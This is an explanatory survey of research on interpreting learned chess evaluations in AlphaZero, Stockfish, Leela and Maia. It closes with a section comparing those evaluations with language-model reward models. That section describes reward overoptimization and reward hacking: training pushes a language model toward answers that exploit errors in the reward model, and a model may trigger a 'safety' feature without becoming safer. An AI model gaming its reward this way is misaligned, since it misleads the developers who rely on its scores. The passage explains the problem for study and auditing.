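Kramnik's reading of the games supports this order. Before seeing these results, he looked at 100 games for each pair of stages, played between the AlphaZero versions from those stages. He thought the version from 16,000 steps evaluated material only crudely and lost pieces in bad exchanges, while the version from 32,000 steps evaluated it well. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, he noticed improvement mainly in king safety.

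The weights show which terms best predict the value, but McGrath and colleagues do not say in their description of the regression how well the six terms predict it together. Without that figure, readers cannot tell how well the formula summarizes AlphaZero's evaluation.

Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, used Stockfish 14.1, which still contained both the handcrafted and the network evaluation. They fit the same thirteen terms to each on 100,000 positions. For the handcrafted score, r² was 0.999, as it should be for a score that the program computes from those terms. For the network's score, it was 0.497. Pálsson's doctoral thesis (2024), *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, reprints the paper.

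With an r² of 0.497, a weighted sum of the old terms leaves about half of the variation in the network's score unexplained. Its typical error is still 71% as large as the error from guessing the average score every time. More complicated formulas might do better with the same terms, but they would lose the simple addition that made the old printout easy to read.

Pálsson and Björnsson also used Shapley values to compare the terms, with terms in place of pieces and r² in place of the score. A term's value is the average improvement in r² from adding it to the formula, so the values should add up to the complete formula's r². For the handcrafted evaluation they add up to 1.00. For the network they add up to 0.75, although the complete formula's r² is 0.497, and neither the paper nor the thesis explains why. The table therefore gives each term's share of its column's total, and the network's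 shares are still only a rough guide.

| Term | Network | Handcrafted |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 55.0% | 57.3% |
| Winnable | 25.0% | 14.7% |
| Passed pawns | 7.3% | 4.5% |
| Imbalance | 5.3% | 7.6% |
| Mobility | 3.1% | 3.5% |
| King safety | 2.5% | 8.6% |
| The seven others | 1.7% | 3.8% |

Pálsson and Björnsson concluded that the network puts less weight on material, but the two shares for material are nearly equal. The difference in king safety is much larger.

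The small share for king safety shows that Stockfish's handcrafted formula for it fits the network badly, not that the network neglects the king. Pálsson and Björnsson looked at positions where the handcrafted evaluation and the network disagreed about who was better. The handcrafted formula often exaggerated the danger when a queen or rook could attack the king immediately, and the network judged those attacks more realistically. A better formula for king safety might fit well, but someone would have to find it.

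Some of the missing variation seems to come from short tactics. In one position the network's score favoured White, who could attack Black's king and rook at once by moving a knight to f6. In another it favoured Black, who could promote a pawn with check. The handcrafted evaluation needed a search to find either move. No list of long-term advantages would account for these scores.

### What a bishop is worth

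Material is the easiest part of a learned score to express in familiar terms. McGrath and colleagues fitted AlphaZero's value to the differences between the two sides' counts of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, using only positions in which at least one count differed. They adapted this method from earlier work in which AlphaZero learned chess variants proposed by Kramnik. After 128,000 training steps, the fitted piece values had settled close to the ones in chess books, which usually give 3 pawns for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen.

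The estimated piece values depended on how errors were measured. When McGrath and colleagues minimised squared errors, the values came out too low, so they minimised absolute errors instead. Pálsson and Björnsson tried both methods on Stockfish and also got slightly lower values with one of them, but the comparison between the two evaluations stayed the same. Relative to a pawn, the network valued the other pieces slightly less than chess books do, while the handcrafted evaluation valued them slightly more. In both evaluations, pawns became more valuable relative to the other pieces as the board emptied.

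Unlike a list of removal values, these values hold on average for new positions, but they can still be far off in a particular one. In the 2021 position, removing a bishop changed the score by between 1.62 and 4.79 pawns, and the removal values for the two queens differed by more than 7 pawns. The network's average value for a bishop is indeed about 3 pawns, but that figure cannot explain this score.

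### Does the network use what a probe finds?

McGrath and colleagues state that their probes measure correlation and cannot show causation. A probe for king safety may be detecting something that merely tends to occur with king safety. Testing on new positions does not rule this out if the two also occur together there.

Changing the position can't reliably isolate one concept either, because chess concepts depend on each other. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that is open to capture while shielding its own king from attack. Moving the queen to safety would put the king in check, so an experimenter trying to change only one concept would change at least two.

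In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) tested the connection by retraining Stockfish's network. For each of six concepts, they left out every training position in which the concept was true. The retrained network then played 9,000 games against one trained on all the data. The table gives the loss in strength.

| Concept missing from the training data | Loss in Elo |
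|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Only one side has two bishops | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Only one side has two rooks | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Only one side has two knights | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

Pálsson and Björnsson chose the last concept because it should be irrelevant, and the network played about as well without it. They then checked whether probes on the normal network could have predicted the losses in Elo. The accuracy of linear probes correlated at 0.69 with the loss in Elo, but with only six concepts, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 before chance becomes unlikely. Probes detected the pair of bishops and the pair of knights about equally well, yet removing the examples with the bishop pair lowered Elo twice as much as removing those with the knight pair.

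Probes also found concepts that the network had no chance to learn. For the less important concepts, they were about as accurate on the network trained without any examples of the concept as on the normal one. This is possible because the network's input contains the location of every piece, and enough of that information remains after the first layers for a probe to detect which side has two knights. A successful probe therefore does not show that the network learned to use the concept.

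The drop in a probe's accuracy after retraining was a much better guide to the loss in Elo, with a correlation of 0.92 when the probe was a small neural network. But an auditor would have to retrain the evaluation for every concept, and leaving out positions may also remove other useful information. The network that had never seen a position with only one queen valued a queen about half a pawn lower than normal.

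Simple probes can also miss a concept that is present. Pálsson and Björnsson trained a separate network to compress a position into 32 numbers and then rebuild it from those numbers alone. As training continued, the rebuilt position showed more reliably whether White had a queen, but a linear probe on the 32 numbers became less accurate. A neural network probe tracked the improvement.

McGrath and colleagues suggested a more direct experiment in which researchers alter the activations that a probe reads and see what happens in the later blocks. They did not try it and warned that it could put the network into a state that no real position produces, where its output would be incoherent. Later researchers have run such experiments with some of the same Stockfish terms.

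## What do the networks' internal computations reveal?

Researchers can change a few of a chess network's intermediate numbers as it runs and see how the output changes. Unlike a probe, this tests what the network uses. Most of these experiments study Leela's policy head, which suggests moves, rather than its value head or Stockfish's network. The main exception is Pálsson and Björnsson's *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, which probes Stockfish's own evaluation and compares it with the handcrafted terms.

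The policy head is easier to study because a good puzzle has one correct move, while nobody knows the correct value of most positions. Both heads read from the same network body, so findings about the body are also relevant to the evaluation. But when Leela's policy head suggests a bad move, the value head may still have scored the position correctly.

### Swapping numbers between two positions

The Leela network in most of these experiments has 15 layers. After each layer, every square of the board has its own list of 768 numbers. Activation patching tests which of these lists affect the network's choice of move. A researcher runs the network on a slightly altered position in which a different move is best, for example one with a piece moved. The researcher then runs the original position but replaces one square's list at one layer with the corresponding list from the altered position. If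 the probability of the original position's best move falls sharply, the original list contained information that the network needed.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* to test whether Leela's network looks ahead without any search. They collected about 22,500 Lichess puzzles that the policy head solved but a weaker version of Leela did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate on the third half-move by moving a rook to h4.

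In the early layers of that puzzle, only the square they had altered mattered much. In the middle layers, the important square was h4, where the rook will land two half-moves later. In the late layers, it was g6, where the knight lands. The same pattern held on average across puzzles. Jenner and colleagues measured each effect as a fall in the log odds of the correct move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability. At layer 10, patching the landing square of the third half-move lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The average was 0.55 for the most sensitive square in each puzzle other than that square, the first move's landing square and the altered square.

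Attention heads move information between squares. Each head computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, which determine how much information each square takes from every other. In one head, a single weight often carries information from the landing square of the third half-move back to that of the first. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a much larger effect than setting all the other 4,095 to zero. A probe could also read the third half-move from the network with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

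Leela's network works out some of the short tactics that Shannon wanted to leave to the search. Jenner and colleagues could not say exactly how, and they followed only one line of play per puzzle. Their puzzles were also unusual, because in 83% of them the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. Before they filtered the puzzles, the share was 47%. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles, where the reply landed on a different square.

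In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) studied how the same network represents moves further ahead. Using patching and probes, Cruz found traces of the fifth and seventh half-moves, though the seventh was hard to read. Cruz also used 609 puzzles with two good first moves, where the network gave each move a probability of about one half. Disrupting the activations at the square of a later move in one line often made the network favour the other line, which suggests that it takes more than one continuation into account.

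The mechanism depended heavily on the type of puzzle. The head that Jenner and colleagues had found mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player then moved to a different square. It hardly mattered when the player recaptured on the square of the opponent's reply. It was also more important in puzzles that end in checkmate, while a different head was more active in the others. Cruz could not determine whether the network is planning or matching elaborate patterns. In either case, a mechanism an auditor has verified in one type of position may do nothing in another.

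### Solutions that the network finds and drops

The policy head may not suggest the right move even if the network has found it internally. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read a complete set of move probabilities after every layer of the same Leela network. Using a technique called the logit lens, they ran the network up to a chosen layer, set the contributions of all later layers to zero, and passed the result to the policy head. Leela's network rescales its numbers after each step, so they had to adapt the technique to keep that rescaling.

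To check that these early readings were meaningful, the researchers had them play chess against each other. The table gives each reading's rating when it always played its top-ranked move, with the layers numbered from 0 to 14.

| Moves read after | Elo |
|---|---|
| The input alone | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Layer 14, the normal output | 2,268 |

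The top-ranked move often changed during the computation. In one puzzle with a checkmate in two, the network first ranked queen moves highest, then captures, then checks, then a quiet rook move, and only at the end the correct knight sacrifice.

In other puzzles, an intermediate layer gave the right move but the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues. They kept a puzzle only if the full network gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played, so the network could finish the winning line even though it did not choose the first move.

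The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and the correct first move was a check in 76.9%. In 68.3%, Leela chose a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the solutions ended in checkmate.

To test whether look-ahead had failed in these positions, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on them. Patching gave the same pattern as in solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects, and a probe could identify the third half-move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In one example, setting the single attention weight to zero lowered the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. The network was therefore still looking ahead, and its final output depended on this to some extent, but something else outweighed it. In 63.4% of the puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last exchange of information between squares, so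 the change in those puzzles came in the network's last step before the policy head.

In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head gave the player a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the policy head preferred. An auditor who examined only the learned evaluation would have found little wrong. But the policy head guides Leela's search, so its mistake means Leela has to search more positions before it plays the right move.

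### Stockfish's old terms as instruments

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers prefer safe moves. To measure this, they used terms from the handcrafted evaluation of Stockfish 8, such as king safety and threats. For a term c, the preference at layer ℓ is

Δc = Σ pₘ × [c(after move m) − c(before)]

where pₘ is the probability that layer ℓ gives to move m, and the sum covers all legal moves. Suppose one move raises the player's king safety by 20 centipawns, another leaves it unchanged and a third lowers it by 50. A layer that gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% has a preference of +7 for king safety. A layer with 20%, 30% and 50% has a preference of −21.

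This method only measures what the favoured moves do on the board, using a formula that people can read. Unlike a probe, it does not require the network to represent king safety in any particular way, or at all.

The early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats and exposed the opponent's king. The late layers shifted towards moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

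To test whether this shift caused the failures, Sandmann and colleagues changed the network's activations while it was running, a method called steering. On positions from ordinary games, they calculated the direction in which a small change to the activations would most increase the final preference for a term. They then pushed the activations in that direction or the opposite one:

new activations = old activations + α × L × g

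Here g is the direction, scaled to length 1, L is the average length of the activations, and α is the strength of the push. They chose α using half of a set of 10,000 puzzles, tested it on the other half, and repeated this with 200 random splits.

The best results came from making the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats just before the last layer, with α at −0.5. This raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. Over the full set, the steered network solved 519 puzzles that the normal one missed and missed 129 that the normal one solved. It also solved 71.7% of the separate set of 8,648 forgotten puzzles. Steering in random directions helped far less.

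Sandmann and colleagues went from a pattern of failures to a named term and then to a change, as Vizvezdenec did in correcting the trapped rook. But the terms were not part of the system that Sandmann and colleagues were correcting. They used Stockfish's formulas as a measuring tool to find a direction in Leela's activations.

McGrath and colleagues could read Stockfish 8's term for threats only poorly from AlphaZero's network, yet a threat term gave the best steering result in Leela. Although the networks differ, this suggests that a term can be useful for steering even if it poorly describes what the network computes.

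### Did steering restore the lost solutions?

The results support the explanation that a preference for safety suppresses correct solutions, but this doesn't account for the whole gain. The steered network solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles among the 10,000, but also 34.4% of those that no layer of the normal network had solved. These percentages imply that roughly 240 of the 519 gains were puzzles with no earlier solution to restore. Steering seems to have made the network more willing to attack in general, which helps on puzzles because the solutions are often sacrifices and checks.

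For the same reason, the puzzle score is a poor measure of strength in ordinary games, where most sacrifices are mistakes. Sandmann and colleagues describe the preference for safety as sensible in the positions Leela trained on. It fails in rare positions where the right move looks reckless.

They also checked whether the training target favored the wrong moves. Leela's policy head learns to match the search's visits, so they ran the search from the training procedure on each forgotten puzzle. On average, 93.1% of the visits went to the correct move, so the network would have been taught the solution if these positions had occurred in training. Instead, the network had carried over a pattern it learned from other positions. Checking the training target in an audit would not have revealed this fault.

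Sandmann and colleagues name several limits. They did not find out how the network implements its preference for safety. They found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks but ran the steering and patching experiments on only one. They also used Stockfish's terms as proxies and applied them only to the position after a single move. The network probably uses features that match none of these terms.

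### Half a million features

Researchers can also look for the network's own concepts instead of supplying a list. This is difficult because a single number inside the network is usually part of many unrelated patterns. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these patterns in BT4, a newer Leela network, in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*.

They trained a substitute for each part of the network. If x is the list of numbers that goes into one of the network's calculations, the substitute computes

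z = the 30 largest entries of (Ax + a)

and then approximates the original output by Bz + b. Training sets A, a, B and b. The list z has 16,384 entries, called features, but at most 30 of them can be active on a square at once. This restriction encourages each feature to stand for one recognisable pattern. Lin and colleagues built similar substitutes for the attention heads, which brought the total to about 490,000 features over 15 layers.

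Three chess players, rated from about 1000 to over 2100, judged how consistent the patterns were on a scale from 1 to 5. The features averaged 4.15 for the ordinary calculations and 3.73 for attention, so they were much easier to recognise than the raw network numbers they replaced, which averaged 2.05.

Lin and colleagues then wrote explicit rules for some of the features and compared each rule with its feature's activity. Precision is how often the rule holds on squares where the feature is active. Recall is how often the feature is active on squares where the rule holds. The table gives some of their results.

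| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy knight stands on the square | 100% | 100% |
| One of the player's pawns can capture a piece there | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| The network's favourite move lands there | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| The queens can be exchanged there | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| A check will cost the player a rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| The enemy queen threatens checkmate there | 67.0% | 10.0% |
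| The predicted value of the position is above 0.8 | 89.9% | 41.6% |
| The predicted value of the position is below −0.8 | 83.1% | 77.7% |

The features for simple facts about the board are nearly perfect, but those for tactical ideas are not. The feature for checkmate threats by the enemy queen is inactive in 90% of the cases that its rule covers. Lin and colleagues think that the network divides such ideas into finer ones than the rules describe. If so, an auditor who switched off this feature would leave most of the network's representation of such threats in place. Lin and colleagues selected these features as interpretable examples, so the table does not show how closely a typical feature would match a rule.

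The last two rows show a rare result about the value head. These features activate across the whole board when the network scores the position as nearly won or nearly lost. But they appear in the final layer and mostly repeat the score the network is about to output, so they do not explain how it computed that score.

Unlike the handcrafted terms, the substitutes explain the output only partly. They explained more than 60% of the variance in the output of every part of the network, leaving up to 40% unexplained. Measured by length, the average error was less than 30% of the average output. These figures apply to each part separately and do not show how much of a final evaluation the named features would explain together. Lin and colleagues also report that some features remain hard to interpret and that language models do not yet name features reliably. People would therefore have to examine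 hundreds of thousands of features themselves.

### A missed checkmate

Features are more useful when a researcher can change them and see the effect. Lin and colleagues did this in a position where White could checkmate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8%, which ranked it below a pawn capture on g7 at 35.8%. Such failures are rare, since BT4 found the right move in 99.6% of 20,000 puzzles with a checkmate in one.

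Some of the network's reasoning was sound. White checkmates by capturing the pawn on h7 with the queen, which the bishop on d3 protects. Three attention features carried the information about this protection from d3 to h7, and strongly suppressing all three lowered the probability of the checkmate from 28.8% to 0.7%. Another feature marked the squares that Black's rook defended, which did not include h7. When Lin and colleagues copied that feature's activity to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn there, the probability fell to 9.3%.

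Lin and colleagues traced the failure to White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate. When they removed the pawn, the network gave the checkmate 91.7%. When they left the pawn on the board but switched off the feature that detects it, the figure was 90.6%. They concluded that the network gives too much weight to defensive considerations connected with this pawn.

The evidence for this last step is weaker than it looks from the jump to 90.6%. Switching off the feature that detects a pawn should have much the same effect as removing the pawn, so the two results mainly confirm what the feature represents. The proposed chain from the pawn to the wrong move runs partly through a feature for exchanging queens. But pushing directly against that feature raised the probability of the checkmate by only 3.6 percentage points, compared with about 62 for the pawn feature, so most of the effect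 remains unexplained.

The diagnosis agrees with the preference for safety that Sandmann and colleagues found in another Leela network by a different method. But it comes from only one position, and finding the cause there does not provide a correction, because information about where White's own pawns are is usually useful to White.

Explaining one move also does little to explain another. Lin and colleagues listed the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves in a position. On average, only 7% of all the features listed appeared on both lists. To explain why Leela ranks one move above another, an auditor would have to interpret two almost separate sets of features, whereas the handcrafted evaluation applied the same thirteen terms to both moves.

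### Does the circuit stay in the same place?

Networks that keep a separate list of numbers for each square are easier to study in this way. Monroe and colleagues trained a substitute with 8,192 features on Maia-3, a network that predicts human moves. Many features corresponded to forks and pins, and some made sense only once the researchers saw which squares activated them. They examined the first 20 features from each layer, an arbitrary selection that makes cherry-picking harder, but they call these results preliminary.

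This gain in legibility did not reduce playing strength. In Leela, the same design was more than 100 Elo stronger than a convolutional network of similar size. The design made it easier to match activations to squares, but it did not show what those activations represent.

Maia-3 also takes the player's rating as an input, so a researcher can make it play like a weaker or stronger player without changing any weights. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, used this to test whether the same attention heads do the work at every level. Litman switched off each of the network's 128 heads in turn and measured the change in the score of a chosen move. The average depth of the calculation is then

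Σ (layer × effect) / Σ effect

If the heads in layer 2 have a total effect of 3 and those in layer 6 a total effect of 1, the average depth is (2 × 3 + 6 × 1) / 4, or 3.

Raising the rating from 700 to 2500 increased the average depth for forks by 0.52 to 0.88 layers in the eight-layer network, depending on the piece. The depth also increased for quiet moves and blunders, so this shift is not limited to tactics. For knight forks, one head in an early layer contributed about the same amount at every rating. Two later heads became four to eight times more influential and together accounted for 30% of the total effect at 2500.

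An auditor who had mapped the network only at a rating of 700 would have underestimated those two heads, even though the weights are the same at every rating. Litman mainly studied a version of Maia-3 with 23 million weights, but initial results for a smaller and a larger version agree. The exact size of the shift depends on Litman's rules for recognising forks. People who study a network with an adjustable setting like this should still repeat their tests at the settings its users choose.

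### Concepts without a name

All the experiments so far describe the network in terms chess players already use, and these terms may fit the later layers less well. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that the early layers of chess transformers matched human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, while deeper layers matched them less closely. To keep familiar opening patterns from helping, part of the test used 240 Chess960 positions that experts had labelled with six concepts.

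In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that human players lack. They treated a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations and searched for directions that distinguish its plans from inferior ones.

They started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo apart, preferred different moves. AlphaZero's search supplied the line of play it considered best and several worse ones. Let zₜ⁺ be the network's activations after t moves of the best line and zₜ⁻ the activations at the same point in a worse one. Schut and colleagues looked for the vector v with the smallest sum of absolute entries, Σ |vᵢ|, for which

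v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻

at every step t. The product v · z measures how strongly the concept is present, so the concept must be at least as strong throughout AlphaZero's plan as in the alternative. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality. Keeping the sum small removes entries that the comparison does not need.

Many such vectors describe nothing useful, so the researchers tested whether another program could learn from them. For each vector, they found new positions that satisfied the same inequalities. They then took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in less than 20% of these positions, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. For the concepts whose results they show, this early version improved more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The test eliminated 97.6% of the vectors.

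Schut and colleagues next filtered the concepts for novelty. They collected the activations that AlphaZero's network produces on AlphaZero's games and on grandmasters' games, and found the main directions in each collection. They kept a concept only if they could rebuild its vector more accurately from the AlphaZero directions than from the grandmaster directions, for every number of directions they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. At these rates, about 17 of 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

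By this definition, a concept is new if grandmasters' games do not express it well. A player may still know the idea but rarely have a reason to use it. The filters also keep only concepts that help a program play more like AlphaZero. This suits teaching better than auditing, because an auditor would also want to find the directions that cause AlphaZero's mistakes.

### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tested the concepts on four grandmasters who had all held a world championship title. Each grandmaster first attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

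| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four improved, but by very different amounts, and the fourth found only one more move. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for any scores that fit these counts and this average. The improvement is still unlikely to be chance, though the evidence is weaker than the published standard error suggests.

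It is harder to tell what the grandmasters learned. They solved different puzzles before and after the lesson, and with four puzzles per concept, one easier puzzle can change the result. The lesson may also have taught them to expect strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, though they think players this strong already look for such moves. They did not run a comparison with random positions for the grandmasters, as they did for the program they taught, and they call the grandmaster experiment a proof of concept.

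In one puzzle, for example, a grandmaster made the natural move of developing a bishop to e3. AlphaZero instead played the bishop to g5, inviting Black to attack it with a pawn, and only then retreated it to e3. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. This leaves White better because Black's pawn is on h6, which exposes the king behind it, but the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

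Schut and colleagues could not name this plan, although chess players know each of its parts. They describe it as using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term goals, and warn that such descriptions may miss part of the idea. A grandmaster solved none of four puzzles before studying this concept and two of four afterwards, so examples can teach something the description leaves out. But a player who finds more of AlphaZero's moves still cannot write down a rule that an auditor could check.

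Schut and colleagues compared the unnamed concept's vector with vectors for familiar ideas, including some of Stockfish's handcrafted terms, and found a positive link to the term for space. The comparison shows what the concept tends to go with, but not when it justifies giving up a queen.

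## How far does the chess record apply to learned values in other AI systems?

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's answers, much as Stockfish's network scores positions. Developers train the language model to give high-scoring answers, so the reward model's values shape how the finished system behaves. Because nobody writes the scoring rules by hand, an auditor faces the same four tasks as with a learned chess evaluation. But few conversations with a language model end in an undisputed result, as every chess game does.

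### From comparisons to a score

People often give inconsistent marks out of ten, but they find it easier to pick the better of two answers. Reward models learn from such choices. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, describe the usual design, in which developers take a trained language model and replace the part that outputs the next word with one that outputs a single number. If r₁ and r₂ are the scores of two answers to the same question, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the chance that a person prefers the first:

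P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

This is the Elo formula on a different scale, with each comparison of two answers treated as a game and the answer the person prefers as the winner. One unit of reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

Training minimises the average error, −ln P, where P is the chance the model gave to the answer the person chose. Suppose the model scores two answers 1.2 and 0.4, which gives the first a 0.69 chance of being chosen. The error is 0.37 if the person chose the first answer and 1.17 if they chose the second, in which case training narrows the gap between the scores or reverses it.

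A reward model predicts the probability that one response is preferred to another using only the difference between their scores. Adding 5 to both scores leaves that probability unchanged, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. Stockfish's developers could tie 100 centipawns to a 50% chance of winning, but a reward model's scores have no similar reference point.

Before reward models, researchers who trained language models by trial and error usually rewarded them with a written formula. For summaries, a common choice was ROUGE, which counts the word sequences a summary shares with one a person wrote. Anyone can recompute a ROUGE score, but a summary can share many words with a good one and still get a fact wrong. A good formula for a backflip is hard to write, but in 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do one from about 900 human comparisons. By 2022 OpenAI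 was using human comparisons to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

The table sets the two cases side by side.

| | Chess | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Readable score | Handcrafted terms | Written formulas such as ROUGE |
| Learned score | Stockfish's network, Leela's value head | Reward model |
| What it learns from | Search scores and game results | People's choices between answers |
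| What uses the score | Search, during a game | Training, which changes the language model |
| Usual test | Games on Fishtest | Benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 |

Fishtest and RewardBench 2 are less alike than the last row suggests. Fishtest tests a whole engine by its game results. RewardBench 2 checks whether a reward model gives the better answer the higher score, which is closer to a collection of test positions. To copy Fishtest, developers would have to train a language model with each version of the reward model and ask people to compare the resulting language models. A fast Fishtest game takes less than a minute, while each of these trials would need a complete training run.

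### Who decides the result?

Silver and colleagues could separate the result of a game, z, from the network's estimate of it, v. For a reward model, people's choices take the place of z, but those choices are also judgements. Suppose a reward model scores long answers higher because the people who compared answers preferred them. Their choices could be mistakes they would regret on reflection, or an accurate record of what they want. A developer cannot tell which from the comparisons, and removing the model's preference for long answers changes the aim as well as the estimate.

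A single reward also can't distinguish a close call from a dispute. If 60 of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B, the model's error is smallest when P, its predicted probability that a person prefers A, is 0.6, which means a gap of 0.41 between the scores. The model learns the same gap whether all 100 people find the answers nearly equal or 60 strongly prefer A and 40 strongly prefer B. Leela's separate probabilities for a win, draw and loss preserve a comparable distinction in chess, between a quiet position and a risky one with the same expected result.

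Even experts often disagree. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared three leading language models with people who graded medical and scientific answers. The models scored about 80 out of 100 for agreement with these people, roughly the same as the agreement between human graders. An auditor therefore cannot treat every difference from one grader as a fault.

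The chess evidence applies better to some of the four audit tasks than to others. An auditor can read or explain a score without knowing the right answer, so the evidence on those two tasks carries over fairly well to other AI systems. The rules of chess define failure, but in other systems someone has to decide what counts as a failure before an auditor can predict failures or check a correction.

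### Training towards the errors

A search tends to find positions that the evaluation overrates, like the leaf with the wrong +200 in the example at the start. Training with a reward model similarly makes high-scoring answers more likely, including those that score well only because of errors in the reward model.

Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent random error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If a developer generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be about 3.5 above the average. About half of that, 1.8, will be quality and the rest will be error.

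In this example the chosen answer is still better than average, but true quality can fall with more optimisation. Leo Gao and colleagues measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained language models to score well on an imitation of the gold model and tracked the scores from both reward models. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score rose and then fell as the language model moved away from its starting point.

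Their formula for the gold score is

R(d) = d × (α − β ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how much the model's answers have changed. The constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data it learned from. With invented values of 1 and 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7. By the time d reaches 7.4, all of the gain is gone, although the score that training optimises may still be rising.

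Some methods train the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they still have this problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits these methods' results when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences.

Language models lack two protections that help keep chess programs from exploiting errors in their evaluations. The first is the opponent. In a minimax search for White, an overrated leaf raises a move's value only if it was Black's best reply. No opponent limits the errors that a language model can exploit. The second is feedback from game results. If AlphaZero steered into positions it overrated, it lost games, and those losses lowered its estimates. A reward model usually stays fixed while the language model trains on it. Developers can collect new comparisons of the language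 model's latest answers, but that takes people's time.

The chess record therefore probably understates the harm a faulty learned score can do. The Go adversary is a closer match because it also trained against a fixed target.

### Named scores and sparse features

Developers can make a reward model more legible by having it predict separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity, then combining them in a weighted sum. This resembles Stockfish's list of terms, but people have to rate every training answer for every quality. Each rating also comes from a neural network, so a reader can see that an answer got a low rating for helpfulness but not why.

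Zhang and colleagues wanted terms that nobody had to rate. They kept the lower half of a Llama 3 language model and added a layer of sparse features, like the ones Lin and colleagues found in Leela. For the largest version, the layer has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at once. The reward is

r = Σ wᵢ zᵢ

where zᵢ is the activity of feature i and wᵢ is its weight. Lin and colleagues' features only approximated what Leela's network computed. Here the reward model itself uses the features, so their contributions add up exactly to the score.

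The new, more readable model still scored higher overall on RewardBench 2. It scored 73.6 with 4.3 billion weights, while a conventional reward model with 7.5 billion scored 71.8. More than two thirds of the lead came from one of the six categories, which tests questions with several equally good answers. The readable model scored lower on safety, with 91.3 against 94.2.

The feature names call for the same caution as Stockfish's name BadOutpost. GPT-4o, a language model, wrote them after seeing text that activated each feature. The feature it described as "ethical considerations" also responds to a routine offer to answer further questions. The one for derogatory and offensive content responds to a mild joke about tourists in a bar. An auditor who trusted the names would think the model being audited rewards ethics, when it may partly be rewarding politeness.

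Zhang and colleagues also corrected the score by changing a single number. When they multiplied the weight of the feature most closely linked to safety, the scores of safe answers to safety questions rose and the other scores hardly changed. This is the closest counterpart to raising the penalty for a trapped rook. But they tested only the scores. A language model trained on the altered reward might still learn to activate the feature without becoming safer.

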